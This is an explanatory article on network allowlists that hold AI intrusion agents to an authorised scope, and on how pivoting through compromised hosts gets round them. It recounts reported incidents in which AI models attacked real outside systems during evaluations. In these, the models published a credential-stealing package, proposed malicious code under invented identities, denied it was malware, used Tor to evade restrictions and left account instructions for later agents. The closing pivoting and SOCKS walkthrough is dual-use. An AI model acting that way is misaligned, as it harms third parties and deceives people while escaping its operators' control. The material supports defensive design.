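# Outbound allowlists on an AI intrusion agent's attack platform, and why pivoting defeats them

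## The attack platform, the authorised targets and the network edge

An intrusion agent is an AI model, given tools and a goal, that carries out a network intrusion with little or no human direction. It searches a network for machines, looks for weaknesses in their software and exploits those weaknesses to take control. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. The agent's tools run on the operator's own machines, called the attack platform, and its traffic initially comes from there. The target scope is the set of systems the operator is authorised to attack.

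An outbound allowlist is one way to hold the agent to that scope. The operator places a firewall, called the edge filter, between the attack platform and all other networks, outside the agent's control. The edge filter passes traffic only to destinations on the allowlist, which stops the agent from scanning or attacking third parties directly. However, the agent's job is to take over machines, and a machine under its control can send traffic from a place that the edge filter does not cover.

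### Who needs a boundary on targets

Penetration testers are the most familiar operators. A client pays them to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, and without the client's permission their work would be a crime. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), warns that testers who put too little effort into agreeing the scope beforehand risk scope creep and legal trouble. XBOW (2026), a company that sells an intrusion agent, writes, "Technical access is not permission." Some techniques can also knock a system or network out of service when testers run them without safeguards, according to *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). A client can accept that risk for its own machines but not for anybody else's.

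Evaluators often measure what intrusion agents can do by running them on a cyber range, a closed network of practice machines. Only machines on the range are authorised targets, because nobody outside it has agreed to be attacked. An agent that leaves the range attacks a third party's systems and also spoils the measurement, because the evaluator no longer knows which problem the agent was solving.

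Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that attackers from nation-states to profit-seeking gangs have begun to use AI in their operations. Unlike a gang, which has no authorised targets, a state service with legal authority over named networks has a scope to keep to. A stray intrusion into a hospital or an ally's telephone company could do harm or give the operation away.

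### Eight hosts and the network behind them

Suppose a security firm runs an intrusion agent against a client company from a single machine, the attack platform. The client has authorised attacks on eight internet-facing hosts (machines on a network), H1 to H8. Each is also connected to the client's internal network, which has forty other machines, including a customer database and the staff's computers. The contract does not authorise attacks on those forty. Nobody can reach them directly from the internet, but H1 to H8 can connect to them because the client's website and mail depend on those machines.

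The agent also needs two outside services: a name server, which translates names such as "example.com" into addresses, and a package mirror, from which the platform downloads software. Both are support services, meaning systems on the allowlist that the agent may use but not attack.

| Machines | Addresses | May the agent attack them? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack platform | 198.51.100.10 | No, it belongs to the operator |
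| H1 to H8 | 203.0.113.8/29 | Yes |
| Name server, package mirror | 192.0.2.53, 192.0.2.80 | No, use only |
| Client's internal network | 10.20.0.0/24 | No |
| Everyone else | All other addresses | No |

The middle column contains address ranges. An IP address is the number a network uses to deliver traffic to a machine. The older, still common form has 32 bits, written as four numbers between 0 and 255. An address range is a block of consecutive addresses. The figure after the slash is the number of leading bits that all addresses in the block share, so a range written "/n" holds 2^(32−n) addresses. A /29 leaves three bits free and holds 2³ = 8 addresses, in this case 203.0.113.8 to 203.0.113.15. A /24 holds 256. A range covers whichever machines hold its addresses, so if the client gives one of the eight addresses to a different computer, that computer is now on the list.

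Addresses that begin with 10 are private. Any organisation can use them internally, and routers on the public internet do not carry packets to them, so the platform cannot contact the customer database directly.

Data crosses a network in small units called packets, each with a header that holds delivery information. The header includes a source address, which belongs to the host that sent the packet, and a destination address, which belongs to the host that should receive it. It has no field for the person or program that prompted the source host to send the packet. A packet that H3 sends to the database carries H3's address as its source, whether an employee, an ordinary web application or an intrusion agent prompted it.

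A firewall is a device or program that controls traffic between networks or hosts. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) describes packet filtering as its most basic function. The firewall compares each packet with a set of rules, using the source and destination addresses, the protocol, the direction of travel and sometimes the port, a number that identifies a service on a host. A plain packet filter ignores the packet's content. Filtering incoming packets is called ingress filtering, and filtering outgoing packets is called egress filtering. Scarfone and Hoffman advise organisations to block all incoming and outgoing traffic that their policy does not expressly permit. An outbound allowlist applies that advice to the attack platform's outgoing traffic.

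A network's edge is the boundary where traffic enters and leaves it. In the example, the operator controls the edge between the attack platform and the internet, and the client has its own edge between the internet and its machines. Unless stated otherwise, "the edge" means the operator's. Every packet from the platform to H3 crosses it, while a packet from H3 to the customer database stays within the client's premises. MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, therefore treats lateral traffic, which passes between internal machines, as something to filter alongside ingress and egress traffic. Scarfone and Hoffman observed as early as 2009 that attacks between internal hosts often bypass network firewalls.

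### An instruction, a check in the tools, a rule in the network

An operator can state the boundary in plain language and rely on the agent to respect it. In *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark for penetration-testing agents, the prompt, which is the text that gives the agent its task, defines the scope as one web origin and the paths under it and forbids actions beyond them. Written instructions can express almost any limit, including ones unrelated to addresses, such as a ban on destructive actions. But they work only if the agent interprets them correctly and complies. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving the stated scope, and they found large differences in how well models kept to it. They also point out that a single out-of-scope action can breach the client's boundary.

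The operator can instead put ordinary software between the agent and its tools to check each action before it runs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) describes a case much like the running example, in which a security firm has an agent that audits a client's web systems. In that case, the operator writes the scope as patterns of domain names, software converts these into a rule over destination address and port, and a monitor applies the rule to the agent's actions.

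A check in this position can consider what an action would do as well as where it goes. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which uses a second model to judge each proposed tool call, gives the example of a helpdesk application that the agent may read but not alter. The agent proposes a request that would reassign a ticket. The host is permitted and the function is openly advertised, but the request breaks the rules of engagement, and no fixed list of web addresses could have encoded that in advance.

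Tool checks cover only the cases their programmers routed through them. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) documents software in which a signed token names the hosts that a run may attack. When a tester added an unauthorised host to the run's scope, the guard removed it. But when the run's main target was itself unauthorised, the software carried out reconnaissance on it anyway and logged the start of the run as allowed. All 312 of the project's unit tests passed, including 27 on tokens and scope.

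A web page or a name server can redirect an agent to a host that nobody listed. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes this as a common failure of aggressive agents. It proposes a separate check on every newly discovered host, with a human deciding when the result is uncertain.

The remaining option is a rule in the network. The edge filter compares the destination address of each outgoing packet with the allowlist and drops the packet if it finds no match. It applies this rule regardless of what the agent believes or intends. The agent may have misread the contract, lost track of it after ten hours of work, followed a redirect, or believed a message planted on the target's website claiming that the neighbouring company is also in scope. It may also understand the limit and ignore it. In every case, a direct attack on the neighbour requires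 sending packets to the neighbour's address, and the filter drops them.

Aikido, a vendor of AI penetration tests, includes network-level enforcement of scope in its minimum safety requirements because, it says, agents drift. XBOW says in *Scope configuration* that it enforces customers' domain rules at the network level and blocks any unlisted domain. It labels the list of low-priority areas "Not enforced", because the agent gives those areas less attention but may still touch them.

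XBOW's rules also distinguish domains that the agent may attack from domains that it may only visit, such as a sign-in service. An address allowlist cannot enforce this distinction, because a visit and an attack can go to the same address and port. That requires a control that inspects the request itself. The same limit applies to the support services in the running example, where the allowlist can admit the package mirror but cannot by itself stop the agent from attacking it.

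### A real arrangement: the university penetration test

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues published a comparison of human and AI testers on the live computer science networks of a large research university. The scope was about 8,000 hosts in 12 subnets (address ranges that form separate parts of a network). Seven subnets were public, and five could be reached only through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the university's network. The testers were ten professionals, six existing agents and ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model directs a changing group of sub-agents. The better of two ARTEMIS runs found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall.

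The AI agents' attack platform was a virtual machine that the university had set up in Google's cloud, the same kind the humans used. The prompt described it as a "jumpbox", a machine used to enter another network, and stated that all its outbound traffic went through the VPN. The prompt then listed the approved address ranges, the public ones containing 32 to 2,048 addresses each, and included an instruction not to access or test any address outside them.

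So the boundary was an instruction, which the researchers reinforced with two modules inside ARTEMIS. One took the scope into account when writing the sub-agents' prompts, and the other checked whether each reported finding was in scope, but only after the agent had acted. The researchers also relied heavily on human monitoring. A team member watched every session live, and a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. They could stop a run by killing the agent's process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection.

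Lin and colleagues do not report any network rule that limited the platform's outbound destinations. The VPN determined the route packets took, not which destinations they could reach. A filter at the far end of the tunnel could have limited destinations, but the paper describes none. The only firewall setting it mentions left all inbound ports open so that machines the testers had broken into could connect back. Cutting the platform's connection was also a network measure, but it blocked all traffic instead of filtering by address. A firewall on the jumpbox itself would not have been an edge filter either, because the prompt gave the agent administrator rights there without a password, and an administrator can rewrite the local rules.

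The researchers defined out-of-scope activity broadly, as interaction with any system not on the approved list, including other university systems, outside vendors and cloud providers. They observed none. That is encouraging, but there were few runs, all under constant human observation, and ARTEMIS ran as many as eight sub-agents at once, which is a lot for one person to follow. The scope also included private subnets as well as public ones, so an agent that moved from a public server into one of those subnets would still have had permission. In the running example, the same kind of move, from H3 to the customer database, is a breach.

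An operator who cannot spare a person to watch every run will want the network to enforce the scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) calls for egress filters that "make it impossible for the AI to go out-of-scope". A firewall rule can't ensure that, because it controls only packets leaving the platform. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, a governance standard, has one requirement for validating address ranges and a separate one for "Network Boundary and Lateral Movement Enforcement". XBOW also warns that an autonomous agent may pivot, that is, work onward from a compromised machine, along a path nobody anticipated when agreeing the scope. If the agent takes over H3, even a perfect filter at the operator's edge does not limit which machines the agent reaches from there.

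## What an outbound allowlist checks and which contacts it blocks

The simplest edge filter checks only each packet's header, which does not contain the identity of whoever owns the machine at the other end.

### One connection attempt

Suppose the agent in the running example tries to open a web page on H3. One of its tools requests a connection to H3's address, 203.0.113.10, on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The platform's operating system then creates a packet with the platform's address as the source and H3's as the destination, and sends it through the edge filter, which is on the only route to the internet.

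The filter first checks its state table, which records the connections it has already approved. This connection isn't there, so the filter checks the allowlist. The entry for H1 to H8 is 203.0.113.8/29, so the filter sets the last three bits of the destination address to zero and compares the result with 203.0.113.8. H3's address ends in 10, which is 00001010 in binary. Setting the last three bits to zero gives 00001000, or 8, so the packet matches. The address 203.0.113.16, which might belong to another customer of the same hosting company, still ends in 16 after this step, so it does not match.

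The filter passes the packet to H3 and records the protocol, both addresses and both ports in a state table entry. When H3 replies, the filter matches the reply to that entry and lets it in. Later packets in the same connection usually pass because they match the entry, without being checked against the allowlist again, until the connection closes or has been idle for a set time.

The packet to 203.0.113.16 matches no entry, so it reaches the filter's last rule, which drops everything that no earlier rule admitted. Engineers call this default-deny. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) under the name "fail-safe defaults". They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate work and draw a complaint, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and can go unnoticed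 for years. An operator who forgets to list H6 will find out as soon as the agent reports that H6 doesn't answer. An allowlist combines "Block everything by default" and "Limit destination hosts", which MITRE's *Outbound Traffic Filtering* lists as separate strategies for writing outbound rules.

The operator also chooses how the filter refuses a connection. It can drop the packet silently, in which case the agent's tool waits until it times out, just as it would if the destination machine were switched off. Or it can return a refusal message, which saves time because the attempt fails at once, but also reveals to the agent that a filter exists. In both cases the filter can log the time, source, destination, port and decision. A logged refusal shows that something on the platform tried to connect to something outside the scope.

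It is hard to find a public description of an attack platform that documents a default-deny address filter in this much detail. XBOW's network-level rules come close, but they list domain names instead of addresses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, publishes a protocol for isolating agents by restricting their tools, the host machine they run on and their network access. In its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI says it uses "fine-grained network controls" in all its evaluations except the kind that went wrong in July 2026. Those controls could be a default-deny address list, a list of domain names or something else, so AISI's other evaluations are a plausible but unconfirmed example.

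### Names, the name server and IPv6

Agents mostly refer to hosts by name, but the filter does not check names. To open "shop.client.example", the agent's tool queries the name server at 192.0.2.53, receives an address, and then tries to connect to that address. The filter checks the query and the connection separately. It allows the query because the name server is on the list, and it allows or blocks the connection based on the address the name server returned.

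An operator whose contract defines the scope by name therefore has to convert the names to addresses. The simplest way is to look up every name before the run and list the resulting addresses, but this list goes out of date if the client moves a site. Some firewalls repeat the lookup at intervals, or watch the name server's answers and admit each address for as long as the answer remains valid. That keeps the list current, but it also gives whoever controls the name's record control of an entry on the allowlist. If a marketing agency hosts "campaign.client.example" on its own server, the filter will let the agent reach that server, even though the agency never signed the contract.

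A web proxy, which receives requests and forwards them, can check the name itself. In an encrypted web connection, the name normally travels in a field called Server Name Indication. The sender fills in that field, so an agent could put an approved name on a connection to an unapproved address. A proxy can prevent this by ignoring the address the platform supplied, looking up the approved name and connecting to the address it finds.

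The name server forwards queries that it cannot answer, so a query about a third party's domain can reach the third party's name server even though the platform sent it only to 192.0.2.53. The operator can prevent this by running a name server that answers queries for names in scope and refuses the rest.

Many hosts have both a 32-bit IPv4 address and a newer, 128-bit IPv6 address. The IPv4 entry 203.0.113.8/29 does not cover H3's IPv6 address. On Linux, iptables filters only IPv4 and a companion program, ip6tables, filters IPv6, so an operator can write a strict list in one and leave the other open. If no target needs IPv6, the easy fix is to give the platform no IPv6 route.

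If some targets do need IPv6, the size of its address ranges becomes a problem. A single network segment normally gets a /64, which holds 2⁶⁴ addresses, about 18 billion billion. Organisations also often give internal machines publicly routable IPv6 addresses, because these addresses are not scarce. In the running example, the customer database has a private address that the internet does not route. If it had a publicly routable IPv6 address instead, the client's firewall and the operator's allowlist might be the only barriers between the platform and the database, and an entry for the whole /64 could let the platform's traffic through the allowlist. The operator should list each target's individual address.

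### The narrow guarantee

If everything works, every packet that leaves through the edge carries an allowlisted destination address. This guarantee does not cover the packet's content or effect, or anything that H3 sends afterwards.

Even this limited blocking depends on conditions that computer scientists worked out for a different purpose. In 1972, James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data or a device against a record of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it on every attempt, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder called the second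 requirement "complete mediation", meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply this thinking to AI agents in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the agent as an untrusted user and the software that runs it as the kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to everything else. They argue that written guidance in the agent's files cannot replace the kernel's access control, because later text can override it. An edge filter is a reference monitor for a single kind of access, sending packets from the platform to other networks, and Anderson's requirements apply to it fairly directly.

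Complete mediation means that the platform must have no way out except through the filter. A second network card, a wireless connection or a VPN that bypasses the filter would break the guarantee. So would the management link, which the operator's staff use to start runs and collect results, if the platform can open connections across it. Operators can check for such routes before a run by trying to reach an unlisted machine of their own from the platform. The attempt should fail over every interface and with both kinds of address.

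The state table can also undermine mediation. Suppose the operator leaves all inbound ports open, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and a machine that is not on the allowlist connects to the platform. A typical filter records the connection and then passes the platform's replies to that machine, even though its address is unlisted. To prevent this, the operator must either accept incoming connections only from allowlisted addresses or check outgoing replies against the list as well.

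Saltzer and Schroeder asked designers to be sceptical of any scheme that stores the result of a check. Suppose the client withdraws H5 from the test at noon because the machine has become unstable. If the operator only deletes H5 from the allowlist, a connection opened at 11:50 keeps its entry in the state table and the filter goes on passing its packets, so the operator must delete that entry too.

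To protect the allowlist from tampering, the operator must give the agent no control over its rules. The filter should run on a separate device or in a separate layer of the cloud provider's network, and the platform should hold no password or key for it. Agent software often lacks this kind of separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used general-purpose agents and found that all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took control of that code also controlled file access. Separating the filter helps only if the services on the allowlist are secure. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in the package-installation service of their isolated test environment.

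Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough to test because a rule that looks right can fail in practice. AISI had such a failure on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let a model forge connections that appeared to start inside the range. The model could then reach protected internal services from its own attack machine without first breaking into the outward-facing hosts. An edge filter that checks only destinations is less exposed to such forgery, because a false source address does not add a destination to the list. But a firewall that serves several platforms, each with its own list, has to identify which platform sent each packet. It should do this by the cable or virtual interface on which the packet arrived, because the platform itself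 writes the source address.

Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism. Even a flawless reference monitor will enforce a wrong list, so the operator also needs an allowlist that matches the target scope.

### An address is not an owner

The client's authorisation covers machines that the client owns or is responsible for, but the allowlist contains addresses. In the running example the two match, because only H1 to H8 use the eight addresses in the range. On the modern internet, machines often share addresses, so the two may not match.

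Many websites sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers around the world receive requests for the site, answer those they can and forward the rest. Ordinarily a site keeps the same few addresses. In *The Ties that un-Bind* (2021), Marwan Fayed and colleagues described a new system for Cloudflare, a large CDN, in which the name server picks an address at random each time someone looks up a site's name. They showed that this works for more than 20 million domains and services with a pool of about 4,000 addresses, then with 256, and finally with one. The CDN's servers can still tell the sites apart because each request includes the site's name.

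An address filter blocks either too much or too little here. With the pool of 4,000, an operator who looks up the client's site once and lists the answer will probably block the agent's next attempt, because the chance that a second lookup returns the same address is about one in 4,000. If the operator lists the whole pool, or if the pool is a single address, the filter lets the agent reach the client's site and the other 20 million, even though every packet still satisfies the narrow guarantee. The agent would also be sending its attacks to the CDN's own machines, which the client cannot authorise.

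A proxy that checks names could separate the client's site from its neighbours on the CDN. This has become somewhat harder since Firefox and Chrome turned on Encrypted Client Hello in 2023, an extension that hides the requested name from devices along the route. An operator can refuse such connections or have the proxy decrypt and inspect the traffic, which is reasonable on a platform the operator owns. For targets, though, it is cleaner to ask the client for the address of the server behind the CDN and list only that.

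Addresses also change hands. A cloud provider assigns an address from its pool to a customer's server, and can assign it to another customer once the first gives it up. For *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Eric Pauley and colleagues started more than 3 million short-lived servers in one region of Amazon's cloud over 101 days from March 2021. They received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the available pool. The servers received data, including financial transactions and people's locations, that former tenants' systems were still sending to those addresses. The researchers also found 5,446 domain names that still pointed to such addresses in a way that a new tenant could exploit, 105 of them among the 10,000 most popular domains.

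An allowlist entry is another leftover setting of this kind. Suppose H7 runs in a public cloud, the client shuts it down in the second week of the test, and the provider reassigns its address to a dentist's booking system. The filter still allows that address, and the agent, which identifies H7 only by its address, begins to attack the booking system. Pauley and colleagues did not study penetration tests, so how often this happens is unknown, but they showed that addresses are quickly reused and that organisations often forget to remove references to them.

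Amazon planned countermeasures in response to the study. In *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (2025), Pauley and colleagues later proposed a way of assigning addresses that makes it harder for one party to cycle through the pool in search of useful ones. That would hinder someone who collects old addresses on purpose, but it does little for the dentist, who receives H7's old address by chance. Since February 2024 Amazon has also charged customers for every public IPv4 address they hold, which gives them a reason to release unused addresses and may well speed up turnover.

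The remedy is to make the list expire. MITRE recommends linking the filter to the records of who currently holds each address. In a penetration test, the client could confirm the list each morning, or the operator could remove an entry as soon as the client's cloud account no longer shows the address. If an address changes hands, the filter will still let the agent reach the new holder until the next check, so checks need to be frequent.

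### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

Despite these weaknesses, even a roughly correct list would have prevented a good deal of harm in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. They involved six of the 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one run in 23,500.

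All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The environments came from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until the review. Nothing was in place to check outbound connections, so this was not a failure of complete mediation.

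Anthropic did not rerun the incidents behind a filter, so we can only infer from its account whether an allowlist would have stopped the agent. These inferences assume that the list matched the stated design and contained only the addresses of the simulated network.

In the incident with the most serious effects, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An address allowlist would very probably have blocked this, because the real company's servers were not in the simulated network. A domain allowlist might have failed. If the evaluator had listed the fictional company's domain and the filter had looked it up in public DNS, the filter would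 have received the real company's address and allowed the attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the name clash to human oversight and mentions a model that strayed to another site with a similar name, which a domain allowlist would have blocked.

The mistake also affected other developers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models, in a test at Irregular, broke into a real website with the same name as the simulated company. OpenAI says the evaluator had meant to isolate those tests from the internet too.

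The clearest case is the incident with the widest search, in which an internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others online and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the system as real. A filter would have dropped the first packet to each of those targets, except any that shared an address with an allowed host. It would also have logged thousands of refusals, which an operator could have noticed the same day. Anthropic discovered all three of its incidents in late July, although the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not detected anything.

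### The published Python package

In the remaining, harder incident, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the simulated environment that told a fictional company's new developers to install a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry from which Python users install software. Claude reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the fictional company's machines would install it. It registered an email address, used that to open a PyPI account, and uploaded the package. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, including a security company's malware scanner. Claude's code sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems.

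The platform uploaded the package to the PyPI registry, and the 15 systems fetched it from there, so the platform sent no packets to those systems to infect them. An edge filter could have prevented the infections only at or before the upload, and whether it would have done so depends on whether PyPI was on the allowlist.

The evaluation's prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, so an allowlist consistent with the prompt would have left out PyPI, and the upload would have failed. But many operators would want to include PyPI, because intrusion tools are often written in Python and an agent that can't install packages is less capable. An address filter treats uploads to the registry the same as downloads from it.

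Even with PyPI on the list, a strict filter might have stopped the attack earlier. Claude needed an email address to register, and it tried several ways of getting a phone number before it found an email provider that did not require one. An operator has no obvious reason to allowlist a free email provider, and without an email address Claude could not have created the account or uploaded the package. This protection depends partly on luck, because it would disappear if the agent found a working PyPI password on a machine in the exercise. The filter would also have blocked the last stage, in which Claude used the stolen credentials against the security company, if Claude connected to the company from its own platform, but it could not have undone what the package had already done on 15 machines.

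The package mirror in the running example is a better option, because it can hold copies of the registry's packages. If the operator runs the mirror, and the mirror accepts no uploads and forwards no requests to the public registry, the agent can get packages but cannot publish them. The filter then needs no entry for PyPI.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's evaluators deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. They ran seven models on an existing cyber range and a new one to compare the two, for a total of 122 runs. AISI found that in ten of these runs, agents had acted outside the test against real people and organisations, taking 19 such actions in total. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

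That is a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted attempts. Most AISI agents knew or could easily find out that they had internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt had made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found a project it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. Willison (2026) reproduces the sequence from AISI's technical report. The agent proposed a malicious change to the project's code, emailed both maintainers under invented identities and sent them files. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer. A maintainer refused the change. The agent had used Tor,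 a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, and AISI noticed the run because data was leaving through Tor.

AISI wanted its agents to have tools, and many security tools are on GitHub, so an operator in AISI's position might have allowlisted GitHub along with the range. The table gives the likely outcomes with and without GitHub on the allowlist. These outcomes are inferences, like the answers about Anthropic's incidents.

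| What the agent did | Only the range on the list | The range and GitHub on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed a malicious change on GitHub | Blocked | Allowed, if the agent has an account |
| Left messages on GitHub for other agents | Blocked | Allowed, if the agent has an account |
| Connected through Tor | Blocked | Blocked |
| Emailed maintainers from outside mail services | Blocked | Blocked |
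| Sent files through a transfer service | Blocked | Blocked |

Adding just GitHub to the allowlist for convenience would therefore have reopened the route to the worst action. The need for an email address might again have made it harder to create an account. But one agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them, so a single account could have served many runs. As with PyPI, the operator would do better to copy the tools to a mirror and leave GitHub off the list.

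Willison was surprised mainly that AISI had run such agents without any network sandboxing. Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If he is right, clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent this. Anthropic similarly says that in its own incidents, Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

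*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on that question. The researchers restarted the model from the point in its most serious run just before it submitted the malicious change. They simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet, and edited the summary of earlier work from which it continued. When they added 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples. An explicit prohibition evidently helps a great deal, and it might work better still in the prompt, where operators would normally put it. But 3 in 25 is a poor failure rate for a boundary that protects strangers, and the researchers themselves call for environments in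 which a model could not act outside the scope even if it tried.

CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic added a classifier when it resumed external testing in August. The classifier is a model that monitors for escape attempts or unexpected internet access and blocks the action before it runs. Unlike an address filter, it can take context into account, but it can stop only the attempts it recognises. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. These restrictions will make the tests somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can look up a newly published weakness or fetch an obscure tool mid-operation, while an agent behind a strict allowlist can use only what its operator provided in advance.

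## How a compromised machine sends traffic the edge never sees

An allowlist would have stopped most of the attacks in those incidents because the agents launched them from their own platforms. Suppose instead that the agent in the running example has kept to its list, found a flaw in H3's website and taken control of the machine, which is what the client hired the operator to attempt. H3 is now a victim, meaning a compromised machine that the agent can give orders to. The platform sends the orders to H3 over a connection called the control channel, and H3 returns the results the same way. The edge filter passes this traffic because H3 is on the allowlist.

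H3 can also open its own connections to the customer database, the staff's computers and perhaps the rest of the internet. Pivoting means using a compromised machine to reach others, so the traffic to them starts at that machine. In *Pivot Attack Classification for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Marques, Al-Khateeb and colleagues (2022) describe it as a tunnel for commands through one or more compromised hosts, which pass them along to the last machine and return the results. They say attackers use it widely because the first machine they get into is seldom the one they want.

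NIST, the US standards institute, defines pivoting more broadly, as an attacker's move from one compromised system to others "within the same or other organizations". That would include an agent that finds a password on H3 and uses it to log in to H4 directly from the platform. The edge filter checks that login like any other connection, so the narrower meaning is more useful when discussing allowlists. But NIST is right to include other organisations, because a victim's connections can reach well outside its owner's network.

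### Lateral movement, redirectors and exfiltration

Pivoting and lateral movement differ, though people often use the terms interchangeably. MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, defines lateral movement as the techniques that adversaries use to "enter and control remote systems on a network". Pivoting is one way to do this, but an attacker can also carry malware into a disconnected network on a USB stick, or plant a malicious file in a shared folder and wait for somebody on another machine to open it. An agent can also pivot without any lateral movement. If it uses H3 only to find out which ports the customer database has open, it has gained control of nothing new, but it has probed a machine that the client did not authorise it to touch.

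A redirector is a relay that the operator sets up to hide its own platform. MITRE's *Proxy* (2020) calls this an external proxy. The victim connects to a server on the internet, perhaps a rented cloud machine, and that server forwards the traffic to the attacker's command server. Anyone at the client who examines H3's connections finds the redirector's address instead of the platform's. An internal proxy is a compromised machine that relays traffic inside the victim's network, and MITRE notes that it can "conceal the true destination" of control traffic. This is a problem for an operator who relies on an address filter, because the filter needs that destination to decide what to block. A compromised machine can also serve as a redirector. The Russian group APT28 relayed its orders to NATO victims through a Georgian military mail server that it had already broken into.

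Exfiltration, the smuggling of data out of a network, is defined by what the traffic contains, and pivoting by where it starts. The agent exfiltrates data without pivoting if it copies H3's own files down the control channel, and it pivots if it has H3 survey the internal network, even if it takes nothing of value. Many intrusions involve both. Marques and colleagues cite a case at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which an intruder pivoted inside the laboratory's network to exfiltrate data about Mars missions.

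### Where the onward connection starts

The simplest way to pivot is to have H3 do the work. The agent sends an instruction over the control channel, and a program on H3 carries it out, opening any connections it needs. For example, if the agent asks which machines on the internal network are switched on, H3 queries each possible address and returns the answers as a page of text. According to MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol*, attackers embed commands, and often their results, in ordinary protocol traffic. At the operator's edge, the whole exchange can look like a visit to H3's website.

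This requires suitable software on H3. An agent whose tools run on the platform may prefer to leave them there and use H3 as a relay, which is any machine or service that forwards or makes connections on the agent's behalf. One common kind of relay is a SOCKS proxy, a program that makes connections on request. Leech, Ganis and colleagues (1996), in *SOCKS Protocol Version 5*, set out the procedure:

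1. The client, in this case a tool on the platform, opens a connection to the SOCKS server, in this case H3.
2. They agree on a method by which the client will prove its identity, or agree to do without one.
3. The client sends a request that contains the address and port it wants to reach.
4. The server evaluates the request. If it accepts, it opens a second connection, from itself to that destination, and tells the client that it has succeeded.
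5. The server copies data between the two connections until one of them closes.

The tool can then work almost as if it were running on H3. If the request contains a domain name instead of an address, H3 looks the name up. Restricting the platform's name server to names in scope does not affect this lookup, because the query starts at H3.

Leech and colleagues designed SOCKS to let programs pass through an organisation's firewall in a controlled way, which is nearly the opposite of the agent's purpose. They expected the SOCKS server to evaluate each request by its source and destination addresses, and they defined a standard reply for connections that its rules forbid. The SOCKS server on H3 could also refuse requests, but the agent installed it and chooses its rules.

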